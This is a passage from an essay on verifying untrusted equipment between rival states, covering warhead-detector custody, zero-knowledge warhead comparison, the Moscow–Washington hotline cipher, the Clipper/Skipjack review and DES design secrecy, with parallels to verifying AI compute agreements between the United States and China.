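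The inspecting state can also choose at random from several identical units, as it could with the duplicate sets under the test-ban protocol. Suppose the host delivers four detectors. The inspecting state picks one for the measurement and another to take home, where its engineers recognise any alteration. The host's chance of cheating undetected depends on how many units it has altered.

| Altered units | Host uses an altered unit and escapes detection | Inspecting state finds an alteration |
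|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 of 4 | 33% | 50% |
| 3 of 4 | 25% | 75% |
| 4 of 4 | 0% | 100% |

These odds would probably deter a host that expected many inspections, because it would soon get caught, but they might not deter one that needed to cheat only once. The calculation also assumes that the engineers at home catch every alteration, and the known weakness of duplicate sets is that they might not.

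### Simultaneous authentication and certification

Both states want to be the last to examine a detector in private, so whenever one does, the other has a reason to examine it again. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) proposes solving this problem with several copies of the same detector. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron all worked at Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory.

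Under this plan, the two states design the system together, cooperate as much as possible on building and testing it, and each keep a reference copy. The host then certifies several more copies. The inspecting state randomly chooses one of these for the inspection and at least one other to take home and examine. The rest are stored under joint seal as spares. The two states test the unit chosen for the inspection together at the host's site, then use it.

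The plan deals fairly well with the host's fear of spying. The host has certified every copy, so the inspecting state can choose any of them, provided the host guards that copy until the inspection. The inspecting state never examines the chosen copy in private, but it can do whatever it likes to an identical one, and the host could not have known in advance which copy it would take.

Either state can also reject a "black box", meaning any part of the design that it does not fully understand. MacArthur and colleagues list 14 design principles, including simplicity, complete documentation and parts that inspectors can examine fully. Ten of them serve both authentication and certification, so the two sides' demands conflict less than one might expect. The classified American module for Chinese data centres would fail this test, because the whole module would be a black box to China.

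The inspecting state could still get a false result, because the host could alter every copy during certification. The inspecting state must also guard the chosen unit inside the host's building, where the host controls the doors and staff, and protect the other copy on its way home.

The joint test might not expose a rigged unit. The host would probably know which plutonium standard was in the detector, so a host with a hidden switch could choose which result the detector showed. Using simulated pulses instead, which the Trilateral Initiative's specialists had also considered, would leave the radiation detectors untested.

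MacArthur and colleagues acknowledge several of these gaps. They say the practical side of random selection is poorly understood, and they know of no comprehensive study of which tests a host could allow. They also think AVNG explored only some of the issues in joint development and was not a true example of it.

The British and Norwegian designers' biggest assumption is that both states are committed to the agreement, and they explicitly leave aside the case in which one is not. They also expect reciprocity to restrain the host, because today's host will be an inspector on the next visit. Assuming commitment is a sensible way to start designing equipment, but a state wants verification mainly because it fears that the other side isn't committed.

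### Hardware from one state and firmware from the other

Another approach is to divide the device so that each state supplies the part it worries about most. In *An Architectural Approach to Authentication and Certification of Arms Control Equipment* (2018), Benz and Tolk proposed a structure in which one side could provide a module that the other could still trust. They believed it might be a major breakthrough. Brotz, Polack and colleagues at Sandia have since developed a detailed version in *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* (2024).

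Their design extends an older American system with a "red" side and a "black" side. The red side processes the secret measurement and passes only the result to the black side, which communicates with the user. In the new version, the host provides the red-side hardware and the inspecting state provides its firmware, the low-level software that controls it. Each state also provides its own black side.

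The host no longer has to let a foreign circuit handle its secret data, which greatly reduces its fear of a hidden transmitter. The inspecting state no longer has to trust a program written by the host. It also receives the result on its own equipment, so the host cannot simply change a red light to green before the inspectors see it.

The inspecting state's firmware, however, depends on numbers from the host's hardware. Suppose an object's ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is 0.2, twice the permitted limit of 0.1. A hidden circuit could divide the plutonium-240 reading by three before the firmware received it. Even if it worked correctly, the firmware would calculate a ratio of about 0.07 and pass the object. The inspecting state therefore still has to authenticate the hardware.

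The host would need to read the firmware before running it, because a malicious program could leak part of the secret measurement by deliberately giving the wrong answer or slightly delaying the right one. The host would probably also want to release every answer after the same fixed delay.

But if the host reads the firmware before it builds the hardware, it can design a hidden circuit to interfere with that particular program. To reduce this risk, the host could first deliver several identical units, and the inspecting state would choose one to use and another to examine. The host would see the firmware only after that choice. Using an FPGA should help, because the host could not know in advance which logic blocks would perform which part of the calculation. The chosen unit would still need a guard from then on.

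Under split supply, China would build the sealed module's sensitive hardware and the United States would write its firmware. China would no longer have to let an American circuit handle its data, but it would insist on reading the American code, so the United States could not keep that code classified. The United States would also have to authenticate the Chinese hardware, which would probably be far more complicated than a plutonium detector. Jointly designed AI security chips would face the same custody problem once they left the factory.

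## Warhead detectors with no secrets in them

Custody of a jointly designed detector matters because the detector holds secrets once it has measured a warhead, and because nobody can fully check its chips. To address these problems, some researchers have designed detectors that never record anything secret, or that use a processor simple enough to examine completely. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar in 1963, when they needed a cipher machine that both could use.

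### The Moscow-Washington hotline

After the Cuban missile crisis, the American and Soviet governments agreed to set up a teleprinter link for emergencies. The cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, so they had to encrypt their messages, which required compatible machines at both ends. According to Crypto Museum's *Washington-Moscow Hotline*, they used a Norwegian machine, the ETCRRM, instead of an American or Soviet one. The Oslo company STK had developed it around 1953 for Norway's armed forces and NATO (Crypto Museum's *ETCRRM*).

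The ETCRRM combined each message with a punched tape of random characters. Suppose the teleprinter code for a letter is 11000 and the next five positions on the tape are 01100. The machine compares them position by position and sends a 1 where they match and a 0 where they differ, which gives 01011. The receiving machine applies the same rule to 01011 and an identical tape to recover 11000. If the tape is truly random and nobody uses it twice, an eavesdropper who owns the same machine learns nothing about the text. This is Kerckhoffs's principle again. *One-Time Tape Systems* (Boak, 1973), a lecture for NSA staff, applied it to the agency's cipher machines in general.

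Under the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) that set up the Washington–Moscow hotline, the United States sold the Soviet Union four encoding machines, with spare parts, test equipment and technical literature. Each government made the key tapes for the messages it would send and delivered copies through its embassy. Crypto Museum reports that the Soviet Union insisted on making its own keys. The negotiators gave no reason for this arrangement in the memorandum, but it meant that neither government had to show the other its own ciphers. Encrypted speech would have been much harder to arrange in the 1960s without revealing secret technology.

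Crypto Museum says STK was considered neutral, though it was a subsidiary of the American company ITT and Norway belonged to NATO. The Soviet Union probably had better reasons to accept the machine. Soviet engineers could open it and read the manuals. The Americans were going to read every message anyway, so a backdoor that leaked the text to them would have gained them nothing, though a hidden microphone was still possible.

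The United States also took a risk by selling the Soviet Union a machine developed for NATO. Boak explains that the NSA classified its own one-time tape machines partly because an opponent with one in a laboratory could learn what radio signals it gave off, then listen for them near machines in use. Even so, the arrangement lasted. The *Annex to the Agreement Between the United States of America* and the Soviet Union later modernised the link but kept the one-time tapes and let the United States choose the machines.

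### Comparing warheads without measuring them

Warhead inspections are harder because the host has a secret to keep from the inspectors. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposes a way to compare warheads without recording that secret. It adapts zero-knowledge proofs, which cryptographers invented in the 1980s to convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

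A paper in the Institute of Nuclear Materials Management's *Information Analysis Technologies, Techniques and Methods for Safeguards, Nonproliferation and Arms Control* (2014) explains the idea with marbles. Suppose a host wants to prove that two cups hold the same number of marbles without revealing that the number is 37. In private, the host puts 63 marbles in each of two buckets. The inspector decides which cup to empty into which bucket, then counts 100 marbles in each. The host would fill the buckets to bring the total to 100 whatever number the cups held, so the total reveals nothing about that number.

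If the second cup held only 30 marbles, the host could prepare buckets of 63 and 70. But if the inspector paired the buckets with the cups the other way round, the totals would be 107 and 93. The host would have an even chance of getting away with this once, and about a 3 per cent chance of doing so five times in a row.

In a warhead inspection, neutrons take the place of marbles. A generator fires them through the object at a bank of detectors, and some parts block more than others. Beforehand, the host exposes each detector to enough neutrons to make up for those the reference warhead will block. In this example, each detector would count 1,000 neutrons if nothing were in the way.

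| | Detector A | Detector B | Detector C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrons that pass through the reference warhead | 300 | 120 | 450 |
| Host's secret preload | 700 | 880 | 550 |
| Total for a matching warhead | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Total for a fake that lets 240 through at B | 1,000 | 1,120 | 1,000 |

Real counts vary at random, typically by about 32 when the average is 1,000, so 1,120 would be a clear mismatch. This variation could also reveal the secret. If the host set the preload at B to exactly 880 every time, only the number of neutrons passing through the warhead would vary, typically by about 11 around an average of 120. An inspector who saw many results could work out the 120 from that smaller variation. The host therefore preloads the detectors with real neutrons, whose numbers also vary, so the total varies just as it would with nothing in the way.

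The proposed detectors are tubes of gel containing tiny droplets of superheated liquid. A neutron that hits a droplet can turn it into a visible bubble that stays in the gel. The tubes contain no electronics for the host to rig or the inspectors to use for spying. After a successful match, the tubes also hold no secrets, so the inspectors can remove the bubbles by applying pressure, expose the tubes again and check that they work. Inspectors generally could not do this with equipment behind an information barrier. The neutron generator still needs electronics, but it handles no secret data, and each side can monitor the generator's output with its own counter.

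### The Princeton experiment

Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, tested the method at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory. In place of a warhead, they arranged five-centimetre cubes of aluminium and steel under a metal hood, with seven bubble detectors in a row behind it. They measured each arrangement ten times, for about four minutes at a time. With nothing in the way, this would have produced about 1,200 bubbles per detector.

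| Object tested | Chance of a matching object giving a result at least this far from flat |
|---|---|
| Identical to the reference | 47% |
| Left and right swapped | Less than 1 in 10<sup>16</sup> |
| One steel cube added | Less than 1 in 10<sup>16</sup> |
| One steel cube removed | About 3 in 10<sup>16</sup> |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | 1.3% |

The method easily caught three of the four fakes. The fourth would pass if the two sides agreed to reject only results that a genuine object would produce less than 1 per cent of the time. A 5 per cent limit would catch it but would also reject one genuine object in 20. Longer or repeated measurements would better distinguish the fake from a genuine object.

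Detecting a subtle fake might require much longer measurements. In earlier simulations, reported in the Institute of Nuclear Materials Management's proceedings, researchers replaced 7 per cent of the tungsten in a test object with lead and found that a 95 per cent chance of detection might require 32,000 counts per detector. At the experiment's rate, that would take about 18 hours for each object. A stronger neutron source would help, as would extra detectors at the sides to pick up fission neutrons. The experiment used only one viewing angle and one neutron energy, and no uranium or plutonium. It shows that the principle works but gives little evidence of how well the method would catch a realistic fake warhead.

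Testing many objects together makes cheating harder. Philippe and colleagues consider a host that presents one genuine reference warhead and nine identical fakes, with one preload made to match the warhead and nine made to match the fakes. The inspectors assign the preloads at random, so the warhead has a one in ten chance of getting the preload that matches it. If the measurement also misses 10 per cent of mismatches, the host escapes detection 19 per cent of the time. Repeating the test would reduce that to less than 4 per cent.

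### Who chooses the reference warhead

A flat result shows only that the objects are the same. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues (2015), in *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise*, point out that the objects could all be empty containers. The inspectors therefore need good reason to believe that at least one is a real warhead. The host has to supply that warhead, because nobody else has warheads of that design, but the inspectors have to choose it.

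The usual proposal is to take the reference warhead from a missile on duty. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* describes an unannounced visit to a missile base, where inspectors pick a weapon at random and both sides guard it. This is fairly convincing, since a state that put fakes on its missiles would weaken its own deterrent. Marleau and colleagues note that a host might still plant a fake at the base in advance. They suggest choosing several weapons from a large missile force and checking that the weapons match. *Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Verification of Arms Reduction Treaties*, by Goldston, describes a later version in which the inspectors choose some warheads from the deployed force and the host chooses others from storage.

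Choosing the reference warhead at random from deployed missiles is a reasonable answer to the initialisation problem that Britain and Norway left unsolved. But, as Marleau and colleagues point out, the reference has to be present at every later inspection, so the two states might have to guard it together for years. They would then have the same custody problem with a nuclear weapon that they had with the detector.

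### The secret in the preload

The detectors do contain a secret before the inspection, because the preload is a negative image of the warhead. Marleau and Krentz-Wee note in *Investigation into Practical Implementations of a Zero Knowledge Protocol* that inspectors therefore cannot authenticate an instrument once the host has prepared it. In Glaser, Barak and Goldston's approach, inspectors choose among the detectors at random and test them afterwards, when a successful match has hidden the preload.

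An honest mistake could still reveal secret information about the warhead. If the host placed the warhead slightly out of position, its edges would show up in the result. If the neutron generator stopped halfway through, the detectors in the example above would show 850, 940 and 775, and the inspectors could easily calculate all three of the warhead's original counts. Inspectors would also like to see the system reject a known fake, but that test would expose part of the preload. The risk of exposure should deter a host from presenting fakes, but an honest host cannot undo an accidental leak.

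Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015), in *Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, suggest that the host could commit to a result, then check for accidents before showing it to the inspectors. Marleau and colleagues suggest shuffling the detectors so that inspectors see the counts but not where each came from. They warn that letting the host withhold results would make the inspection less convincing, because a cheating host could call every failed test an accident.

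An earlier version of the idea kept the secret out of the preload. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2012) proposed giving each pair of detectors the same random preload. In its marble example, the host prepares ten pairs of buckets and the inspector opens nine to check that the numbers match. If the host had rigged one pair, there would be a one in ten chance that it was left unopened and used in the test. After the test, the inspector compares the last two buckets. This method lets inspectors check most of the preloads in advance, but the warhead version relied on hypothetical detectors that record only selected digits of a count. Bubble detectors are available now, but they use the version with the secret preload.

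Sandia has discussed these difficulties with Chinese specialists. In December 2015, Marleau presented *Authentication Issues in Zero Knowledge Protocols* at a joint meeting of American and Chinese arms control scientists in Beijing.

### A processor from the 1970s

*Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) describes a prototype information barrier that runs on an Apple IIe home computer. Its processor, the 6502, dates from the 1970s and has 4,237 transistors, whereas modern processors have billions. Enthusiasts have photographed the chip, worked out its complete circuit and built a working copy from individual transistors. To rig an original 6502, a government would have had to plan a backdoor decades before anyone designed the detector.

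The prototype uses a sodium iodide crystal to record 262,144 gamma rays and sorts them by energy into 12 broad bands. A template made from a reference object provides the expected count for each band. For each band, the program squares the difference between the measured and expected counts and divides by the expected count. For example, a band with 10,500 gamma rays and an expected count of 10,000 would score 25. The program adds up the 12 scores and rejects the object if the total is above 100. Kütt and Glaser chose this limit arbitrarily, and inspectors and hosts would have to negotiate their own.

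Kütt and Glaser used a cobalt-60 source as the genuine item and the same source with a little caesium-137 nearby as the fake. After 150 measurements of each, the scores clearly separated the two. They expect a real inspection to take two or three minutes. The old computer produced essentially the same energy record as a modern system. But the template seems to have come from the same 150 measurements of the genuine item, so the test did not include a second genuine object. Real warheads of one type differ slightly in age and manufacture, and the limit would have to allow for that.

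The computer's limited power was enough for this task. The program takes up about 4,000 bytes and needs less than 1,500 more for its data. Kütt and Glaser argue that such a weak computer makes a software backdoor extremely difficult. That may be too optimistic, because a hidden switch needs only a few bytes. The better argument is that the program is short enough for engineers from both countries to read in full.

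Factories still make the 6502, and its current manufacturer estimates that total production could have reached ten billion, so finding parts is not a serious obstacle either. Old chips were made before anyone had a reason to rig them, but new ones lack that advantage, and an old-looking chip might be a forgery. A modern factory could fit more than a billion transistors into the area of a 6502, which measures about four millimetres on each side. Kütt and Glaser planned to look for ways to confirm the age of chips or to compare them with the known circuit using high-resolution X-rays.

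The prototype also contains two new circuit cards, which supply high voltage to the detector and turn its signals into numbers. A rigged card could falsify those numbers. Kütt and Glaser have published the designs and say that simpler parts could replace the sealed high-voltage unit. The template is also secret, and making it still requires a trustworthy reference warhead. Kütt and Glaser were considering storing the template on punched cards, which are easier to examine than a memory chip.

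Glaser wrote in *Hardware Security at the Limit* (2018) that almost thirty years of research had not produced a widely accepted system for measuring warheads. The Princeton experiment and the Apple IIe prototype are promising, but neither involved a real warhead or a rival government.

### From warheads to large computations

In principle, zero-knowledge proofs could verify AI training without revealing the data or the model. Marleau and colleagues note that such proofs can confirm the result of any computation by confirming each of its logic gates, but that this is computationally demanding. In 2015 they estimated that proving knowledge of a message with a particular hash could take hours or days. Cryptographers have since made these proofs much faster, but producing one generally still takes far more computing than the original computation. A large training run occupies thousands of chips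 for weeks or months, so a complete proof would require an enormous amount of computing.

A training run also has no obvious reference item. Warheads of one type are built to be alike, whereas developers train a new model because it will differ from the last one. Checking that a data centre is running an approved model is a closer parallel, since the approved weights can serve as the reference. A match would not show that the original approval was sound, just as matching containers might all be empty. It also would not show what the other chips in the building were doing.

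Vintage processors are far too slow to follow an AI data centre's work directly. A fast network link in one of these centres can carry 400 gigabits a second. Even reading a byte on every clock tick, a one-megahertz processor would need almost 14 hours to read one second of that traffic. It could compare a short fingerprint of a model with an approved one, but a much faster chip would have to calculate the fingerprint, and both states would have to trust that chip. Simple components are therefore more useful for a few security-critical jobs than for the whole task.

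The inspectors' last-minute choice is easier to transfer. Marleau and colleagues thought it could be valuable with other kinds of detector too, partly because it reduces how much inspectors need to authenticate the equipment. China could commit to encrypted records of an AI training run before American inspectors chose which parts to check, so that it could not tailor the records to their choice.

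Philippe, Barak and Glaser also describe a single-use device that resembles the sealed module. The inspecting state supplies it, and the host runs it inside a box that blocks radio signals. The host commits to the yes-or-no answer but keeps it private while its engineers take the device apart. If they find nothing wrong, the host releases the answer. China could use an American module this way without connecting it to the outside world, and could look for a backdoor before any information got out. But every check would need a new module, making continuous monitoring impractical, and the United States would have to accept that Chinese engineers would see the design after the first check.

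## Secret American ciphers put to outside judges

China could trust a single-use module only because Chinese engineers would see inside it. The US government has sometimes asked people to trust security equipment without showing them everything. The best-documented attempts involve ciphers from the NSA. The agency advised IBM on the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in the 1970s. It later designed Skipjack, a classified cipher that the government promoted in 1993. In 2013 it published two more ciphers, Simon and Speck, without explaining why it thought they were secure.

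The US government tried third-party review, later declassification and partial disclosure on real cipher designs, and outsiders eventually learned enough to check some of what it had told them. A workaround that could not satisfy Germany or Japan would probably do no better with China. The cases differ from arms control, however, because nobody proposed using the ciphers to check a treaty, and their judges were mostly American academics, American companies and delegates from allied countries rather than rival states. Anyone who distrusted the NSA could also choose another cipher, whereas China might have no alternative if an agreement depended on a particular module.

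### The Clipper chip and its reviewers

In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but let police with legal authority listen to them. Each chip had its own secret key, and two government agencies, called escrow agents, would each hold one part of a copy. At the start of a call, the chip sent a block of data containing the key for that call, encrypted under the chip's own key. Police who had tapped the call could ask the escrow agents for the two parts, combine them and decrypt the conversation.

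Skipjack encrypted the call itself. Because the NSA had classified the cipher, buyers could not check it for a backdoor that would let the agency listen without going to the escrow agents. The president therefore directed that outside experts see the secret details and publish their findings. According to *Critics Belittle Data Security Probe* (Gomes, 1993), the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the civilian agency responsible for the standard, invited 11 people. They had to obtain a security clearance and agree to discuss their findings publicly without revealing how the cipher worked, and six of them declined.

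The other five published their conclusions on 28 July (Brickell, Denning and colleagues (1993), in *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report*).

| Reviewer | Employer | Main task |
|---|---|---|
| Ernest Brickell | Sandia National Laboratories | Specified a set of tests |
| Dorothy Denning | Georgetown University | Refined and ran the tests at the NSA |
| Stephen Kent | BBN Communications | Compared Skipjack with NSA ciphers for classified data |
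| David Maher | AT&T | Developed a way to assess the risks |
| Walter Tuchman | Amperif | Studied how well the chips resisted reverse engineering |

The reviewers met for three days in June and three in July at a classified laboratory in Maryland, and worked separately in between. The whole review took a little over five weeks. Skipjack's designer gave them a complete description of the cipher, the reason for each feature and the history of the design. The head of the NSA team that had tried to break the cipher explained what the team had done. The reviewers said NSA staff gave them the information they asked for.

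### What the panel tested

The simplest attack on a cipher is to try every key. Skipjack's keys were 80 bits long and DES's were 56, so Skipjack had 2<sup>24</sup>, or about 17 million, times as many possible keys. If the price of computing halved every 18 months, trying every Skipjack key would cost as much after 36 years, or 24 halvings, as trying every DES key did in 1993. The reviewers concluded that this attack posed no significant risk for 30 to 40 years.

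They also looked for shortcuts. They used one of the NSA's Cray supercomputers to check whether the encrypted text showed any statistical connection with the key or the original message. They tried two keys that might have been unusually weak, all zeros and all ones. DES has a symmetry that halves the work of trying every key, and they confirmed that Skipjack lacks it. Denning examined whether Skipjack was vulnerable to differential cryptanalysis, in which an attacker has the cipher encrypt pairs of messages that differ in a known way, then looks for patterns in how the encrypted versions differ. None of these tests found a weakness.

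But passing the statistical tests was not strong evidence against a backdoor, because a skilled designer would make the output look random to anyone who did not know the trick.

Brickell and colleagues acknowledged that they did not have the many person-years a full evaluation of Skipjack would take, so they concentrated on how the NSA had designed and tested the cipher. Some of its techniques were more than 40 years old, and dozens of NSA evaluators had tried to break it, many of them for at least a year. From this, the panel concluded that there was no significant risk that the cipher could be broken through a shortcut. This record is good evidence that the NSA had not made a careless mistake, but it would be less convincing to someone who suspected a deliberate weakness, because much of it came from the NSA itself.

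The panel's third conclusion was that Skipjack's strength did not depend on secrecy. The reviewers had assumed throughout that an attacker knew the cipher, in line with Kerckhoffs's principle. They accepted two other reasons for classifying it. Manufacturers who knew the cipher could build devices that worked with Clipper but left out police access, and foreign governments could learn techniques that the NSA used to protect classified information.

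### Objections to the panel

The reviewers worked outside the NSA, but several had close connections with it or with Clipper. Kent already knew some of the agency's classified ciphers. Maher was still working on AT&T's encrypted telephone, which used the Clipper chip. Tuchman had helped design DES at IBM. The NSA had given Tuchman a security clearance in the 1970s so that the two could work on DES together, according to Johnson's *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989*, an NSA history declassified in 2007. Such experience made the reviewers better judges of a secret cipher, but someone who distrusted the NSA would probably have chosen other people.

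A rival state could not have chosen anyone for the panel that reviewed Skipjack, because the cipher's classification prohibited its release to foreign nationals. Even a cryptographer from an ally such as Britain could not have joined.

*NIST Explains Clipper "Review"* (Sobel, 1993) quotes a letter in which NIST said it wanted the panel's experts to satisfy themselves about the cipher "in order to encourage widespread acceptance". NIST argued that the panel was therefore not an advisory committee, whose work the law would have opened to public scrutiny. NIST also had no records of what the reviewers had seen. Any such records were at the NSA, where the review had taken place.

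Sobel was the lawyer for CPSR, a campaign group of computer professionals. Before the review began, CPSR (1993) had acknowledged that the panel might find no trap door. But a favourable report on the cipher could not settle the matter for the group, which opposed Clipper because it thought the proposal served the interests of a secret agency and violated the intent of a 1987 law on computer security.

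Jim Bidzos, whose company RSA Data Security sold competing products, made a more technical objection. He told Gomes that there were "a million other places" to interfere with messages, such as the chip's hardware. The reviewers had looked at the chip's resistance to reverse engineering but described no check that finished chips contained the cipher they had read.

### The flaw in the escrow system

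The panel looked into the escrow system as well as the cipher. NSA staff told the reviewers how the chip would send the police the key for each call, how the government would create the chips' keys, and how the chips resisted tampering. But parts of the system were still being designed in July 1993, so Brickell and colleagues saved their conclusions about it for a final report. The government approved the standard on 9 February 1994 without waiting for that report.

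A few months later, Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a flaw in the chip's key-escrow protocol that let people use the encryption while preventing the police from recovering their keys. The flaw did not help anyone eavesdrop, so it did not affect the panel's conclusion about Skipjack.

NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* said that Blaze's method was too slow for ordinary telephone calls and that anyone avoiding the police would find simpler ways. It added that government researchers had known the police feature could be defeated and had accepted this. If so, they could have told the reviewers during the briefings, but the interim report does not mention this weakness. The final report had still not appeared when Blaze's work became public. Some critics thought the reviewers should have found the flaw themselves. That was a little unfair because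 the panel had openly postponed its judgement, though the government had used the panel's favourable report on the cipher to promote the whole chip.

Clipper's flaw is relevant to the sealed module because both must satisfy two parties with opposing interests. Clipper's users wanted privacy and the police wanted access, just as China would want to protect its data and the United States would want evidence. A review that covered only the module's protection of Chinese data could miss a way for China to stop the module from reporting. Keeping Clipper's cipher classified did not prevent a similar bypass, since Blaze could get round the system without knowing the cipher.

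Clipper never won wide acceptance. In a January 1994 letter archived by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, three dozen leading cryptographers urged President Clinton to abandon the chip. In a Time/CNN poll published that March, 80 per cent of respondents opposed it. In July, Vice President Al Gore announced that the standard would apply only to voice calls, and EFF declared the issue dead. The main complaint was that the government would hold the keys, which even a perfect cipher would not have resolved. The public reaction therefore does not show whether the five reviewers had persuaded people that Skipjack was sound.

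### Skipjack after declassification

The US government published the Skipjack cipher on 24 June 1998, nearly five years after the review. Eli Biham, Adi Shamir and three colleagues in Israel began attacking it at once. They could not have served on the original panel because they were foreign nationals.

Skipjack scrambles a message in 32 similar steps, called rounds. Cryptanalysts usually start by attacking a weakened version, with fewer rounds or some operations removed, and then work towards the full cipher. On 25 June, after several hours' work, the Israeli team reported that it could break a 16-round version faster than by trying every key (Biham, Biryukov and colleagues (1998), in *Initial Observations on the SkipJack Encryption Algorithm*). Five days later, it attacked a version with all 32 rounds but without four of the cipher's 320 XORs, operations that combine two pieces of data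 bit by bit (Biham, Biryukov and colleagues (1998), in *Cryptanalysis of SkipJack-4XOR*). By 2 July, it needed to remove only three XORs (Biham, Biryukov and colleagues (1998), in *Cryptanalysis of SkipJack-3XOR*).

| Date | Version attacked | Chosen messages needed | Work needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 June | 16 of 32 rounds | About 36 million billion pairs | Less than trying every key |
| 30 June | 32 rounds, four XORs missing | About 34 million | About 280 trillion steps |
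| 2 July | 32 rounds, three XORs missing | About 500 | Seconds on a personal computer |

Within months, Biham, Shamir and their colleague Alex Biryukov had extended an attack to 31 of the genuine cipher's 32 rounds. The attack did not break the full cipher, and it was only slightly faster than trying every key, so it posed no practical threat.

The new attacks were consistent with the reviewers' main conclusion, because nobody had found a useful shortcut or a backdoor. But Biham and colleagues said from the first day that Skipjack did not seem to have a large margin of safety. The 1993 reviewers had not told the public how close the cipher was to being broken. They had said that it used some of the NSA's best technology, which readers could easily have taken to mean that the margin was large.

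One innocent explanation for the thin margin is that the NSA knew exactly how many rounds Skipjack needed and saw no reason to slow it down with more. The agency may also have been lucky, or have left itself a way in that outsiders had not yet found. Outsiders cannot tell which from the published cipher, though years of failed attacks would make a deliberate weakness less likely. The Israeli team also had a chance to develop methods that were not public in 1993, whereas the original panel had to give its answer in five weeks.

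The attack on the version without three XORs also shows that the reviewers' approval depended on the chips matching the design exactly. If the manufacturer had left those operations out of every chip, by mistake or on purpose, the chips would still have worked with one another. Users would not have noticed, because while Skipjack was secret they had no correct output to compare against. After declassification, anyone who could give a chip a known key and message could run the same encryption on a computer and compare the results. A match would confirm that the chip contained the real cipher, but not that the rest of the chip worked as claimed.

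### The secret reasons behind DES

The government published the complete Data Encryption Standard (DES) from the beginning but kept some of the reasoning behind it secret. The National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, asked for proposals in 1973 and again in 1974. It chose IBM's after consulting the NSA and adopted DES as a national standard in 1977. IBM would not say how it had chosen the eight tables at the centre of the cipher, known as S-boxes. Each table turns six bits into four in a way that is meant to be hard to predict. Many people suspected that the NSA had arranged the numbers in the tables to create a trapdoor.

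At a government workshop in September 1977, specialists concluded that DES was sound but complained that they could not fully assess it without the design criteria. IBM replied that the NSA had learned something sensitive while testing the cipher and had asked the company not to discuss it publicly. This account comes from the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978). For the committee's investigation, staff interviewed people from the NSA, IBM and other organisations and examined more than 200 pages of documents.

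The investigation was another form of third-party review, since the full study stayed classified and the public received only the conclusions. The committee found that the NSA had convinced IBM that a shorter key was sufficient and had indirectly helped to develop the S-boxes, but that it had not tampered with the design and IBM had made all the relevant decisions. Most of the scientists the committee consulted thought DES would be secure enough for at least five to ten years. Suspicion continued because outsiders still could not see why IBM had chosen the particular numbers in the S-boxes.

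The explanation came in 1994, when Don Coppersmith, who had worked on the S-boxes, published their design criteria in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*. He wrote that IBM's team knew about differential cryptanalysis by 1974 and had chosen the S-boxes to resist it. After talks with the NSA, IBM kept the criteria secret because they would have revealed the attack. Other countries could then have used it or protected their own ciphers against it, and the United States would have lost an advantage.

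The attack is powerful because an attacker can follow the difference between two messages without knowing the secret key. For example, the four-bit messages 0110 and 0011 have a difference of 0101, with a 1 wherever they differ and a 0 wherever they match. DES mixes in its key by flipping a message bit wherever the key has a 1. With the key 1100, the messages become 1010 and 1111, which still differ by 0101.

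The S-boxes have to disrupt these differences. For a given difference between two six-bit inputs, there are 32 possible pairs. An even table would produce each of the 16 possible output differences for two of those pairs, but real tables are less even. For one input difference to the first S-box, eight of the 32 pairs produce the same output difference, so an attacker who guesses it will be right a quarter of the time.

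Under IBM's rules, an attacker guessing how a difference between two inputs would change a table's output had at most a one-in-four chance of being right. Other rules made the difference spread into more tables as it passed through the cipher, so the attacker would have to guess right at least 1.6 times per round on average, or about 19 times over 12 rounds. If the guesses were independent, the chance of getting them all right would be at most about one in 275 billion.

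Biham and Shamir had independently discovered the technique and begun publishing it in 1990. Their best attack on full DES needed about 160 trillion messages, or more than 1,000 terabytes of data, chosen by the attacker and encrypted by a machine that held the secret key. DES would have been much weaker with randomly chosen S-boxes. Coppersmith had helped create the design and was now defending it, but readers could check part of the defense themselves by working through the possible pairs to see whether the published S-boxes followed the rules.

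### A stronger design with a shorter key

The disclosure supported the NSA and IBM on the S-boxes, the tables that people had suspected of hiding a weakness. The tables protected against an attack that academic researchers would not publish for more than a decade. The disclosure also supported the Senate committee's finding that nobody had tampered with the design.

Johnson reports that the NSA tried to persuade IBM to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48, and that they compromised on 56. Each bit removed halves the work of trying every key, so the change from 64 to 56 cut that work by a factor of 256. The NSA was helping to close off shortcuts while asking for a key short enough that an organisation with enough computers could find it by trying every possibility. The committee's public statement that the agency had "convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient" was accurate but omitted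 that the agency had wanted an even shorter key.

Critics could see this problem without the secret criteria. At a workshop in August 1976, before DES became a standard, specialists discussed machines that might find a key. Most of them estimated that such a machine would cost $10 million to $12 million to build and that the search would take six months to ten years. One scientist predicted that by 1990 a $72 million machine could search every key in a day. In July 1998, EFF announced that it had built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours. At the same speed, a 64-bit key would have taken about a year and a half and a 48-bit key about 13 minutes.

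More than 20 years passed before this public demonstration, so the committee's forecast of five to ten years was reasonable. But a government with more money could have built such a machine earlier and would not have announced it.

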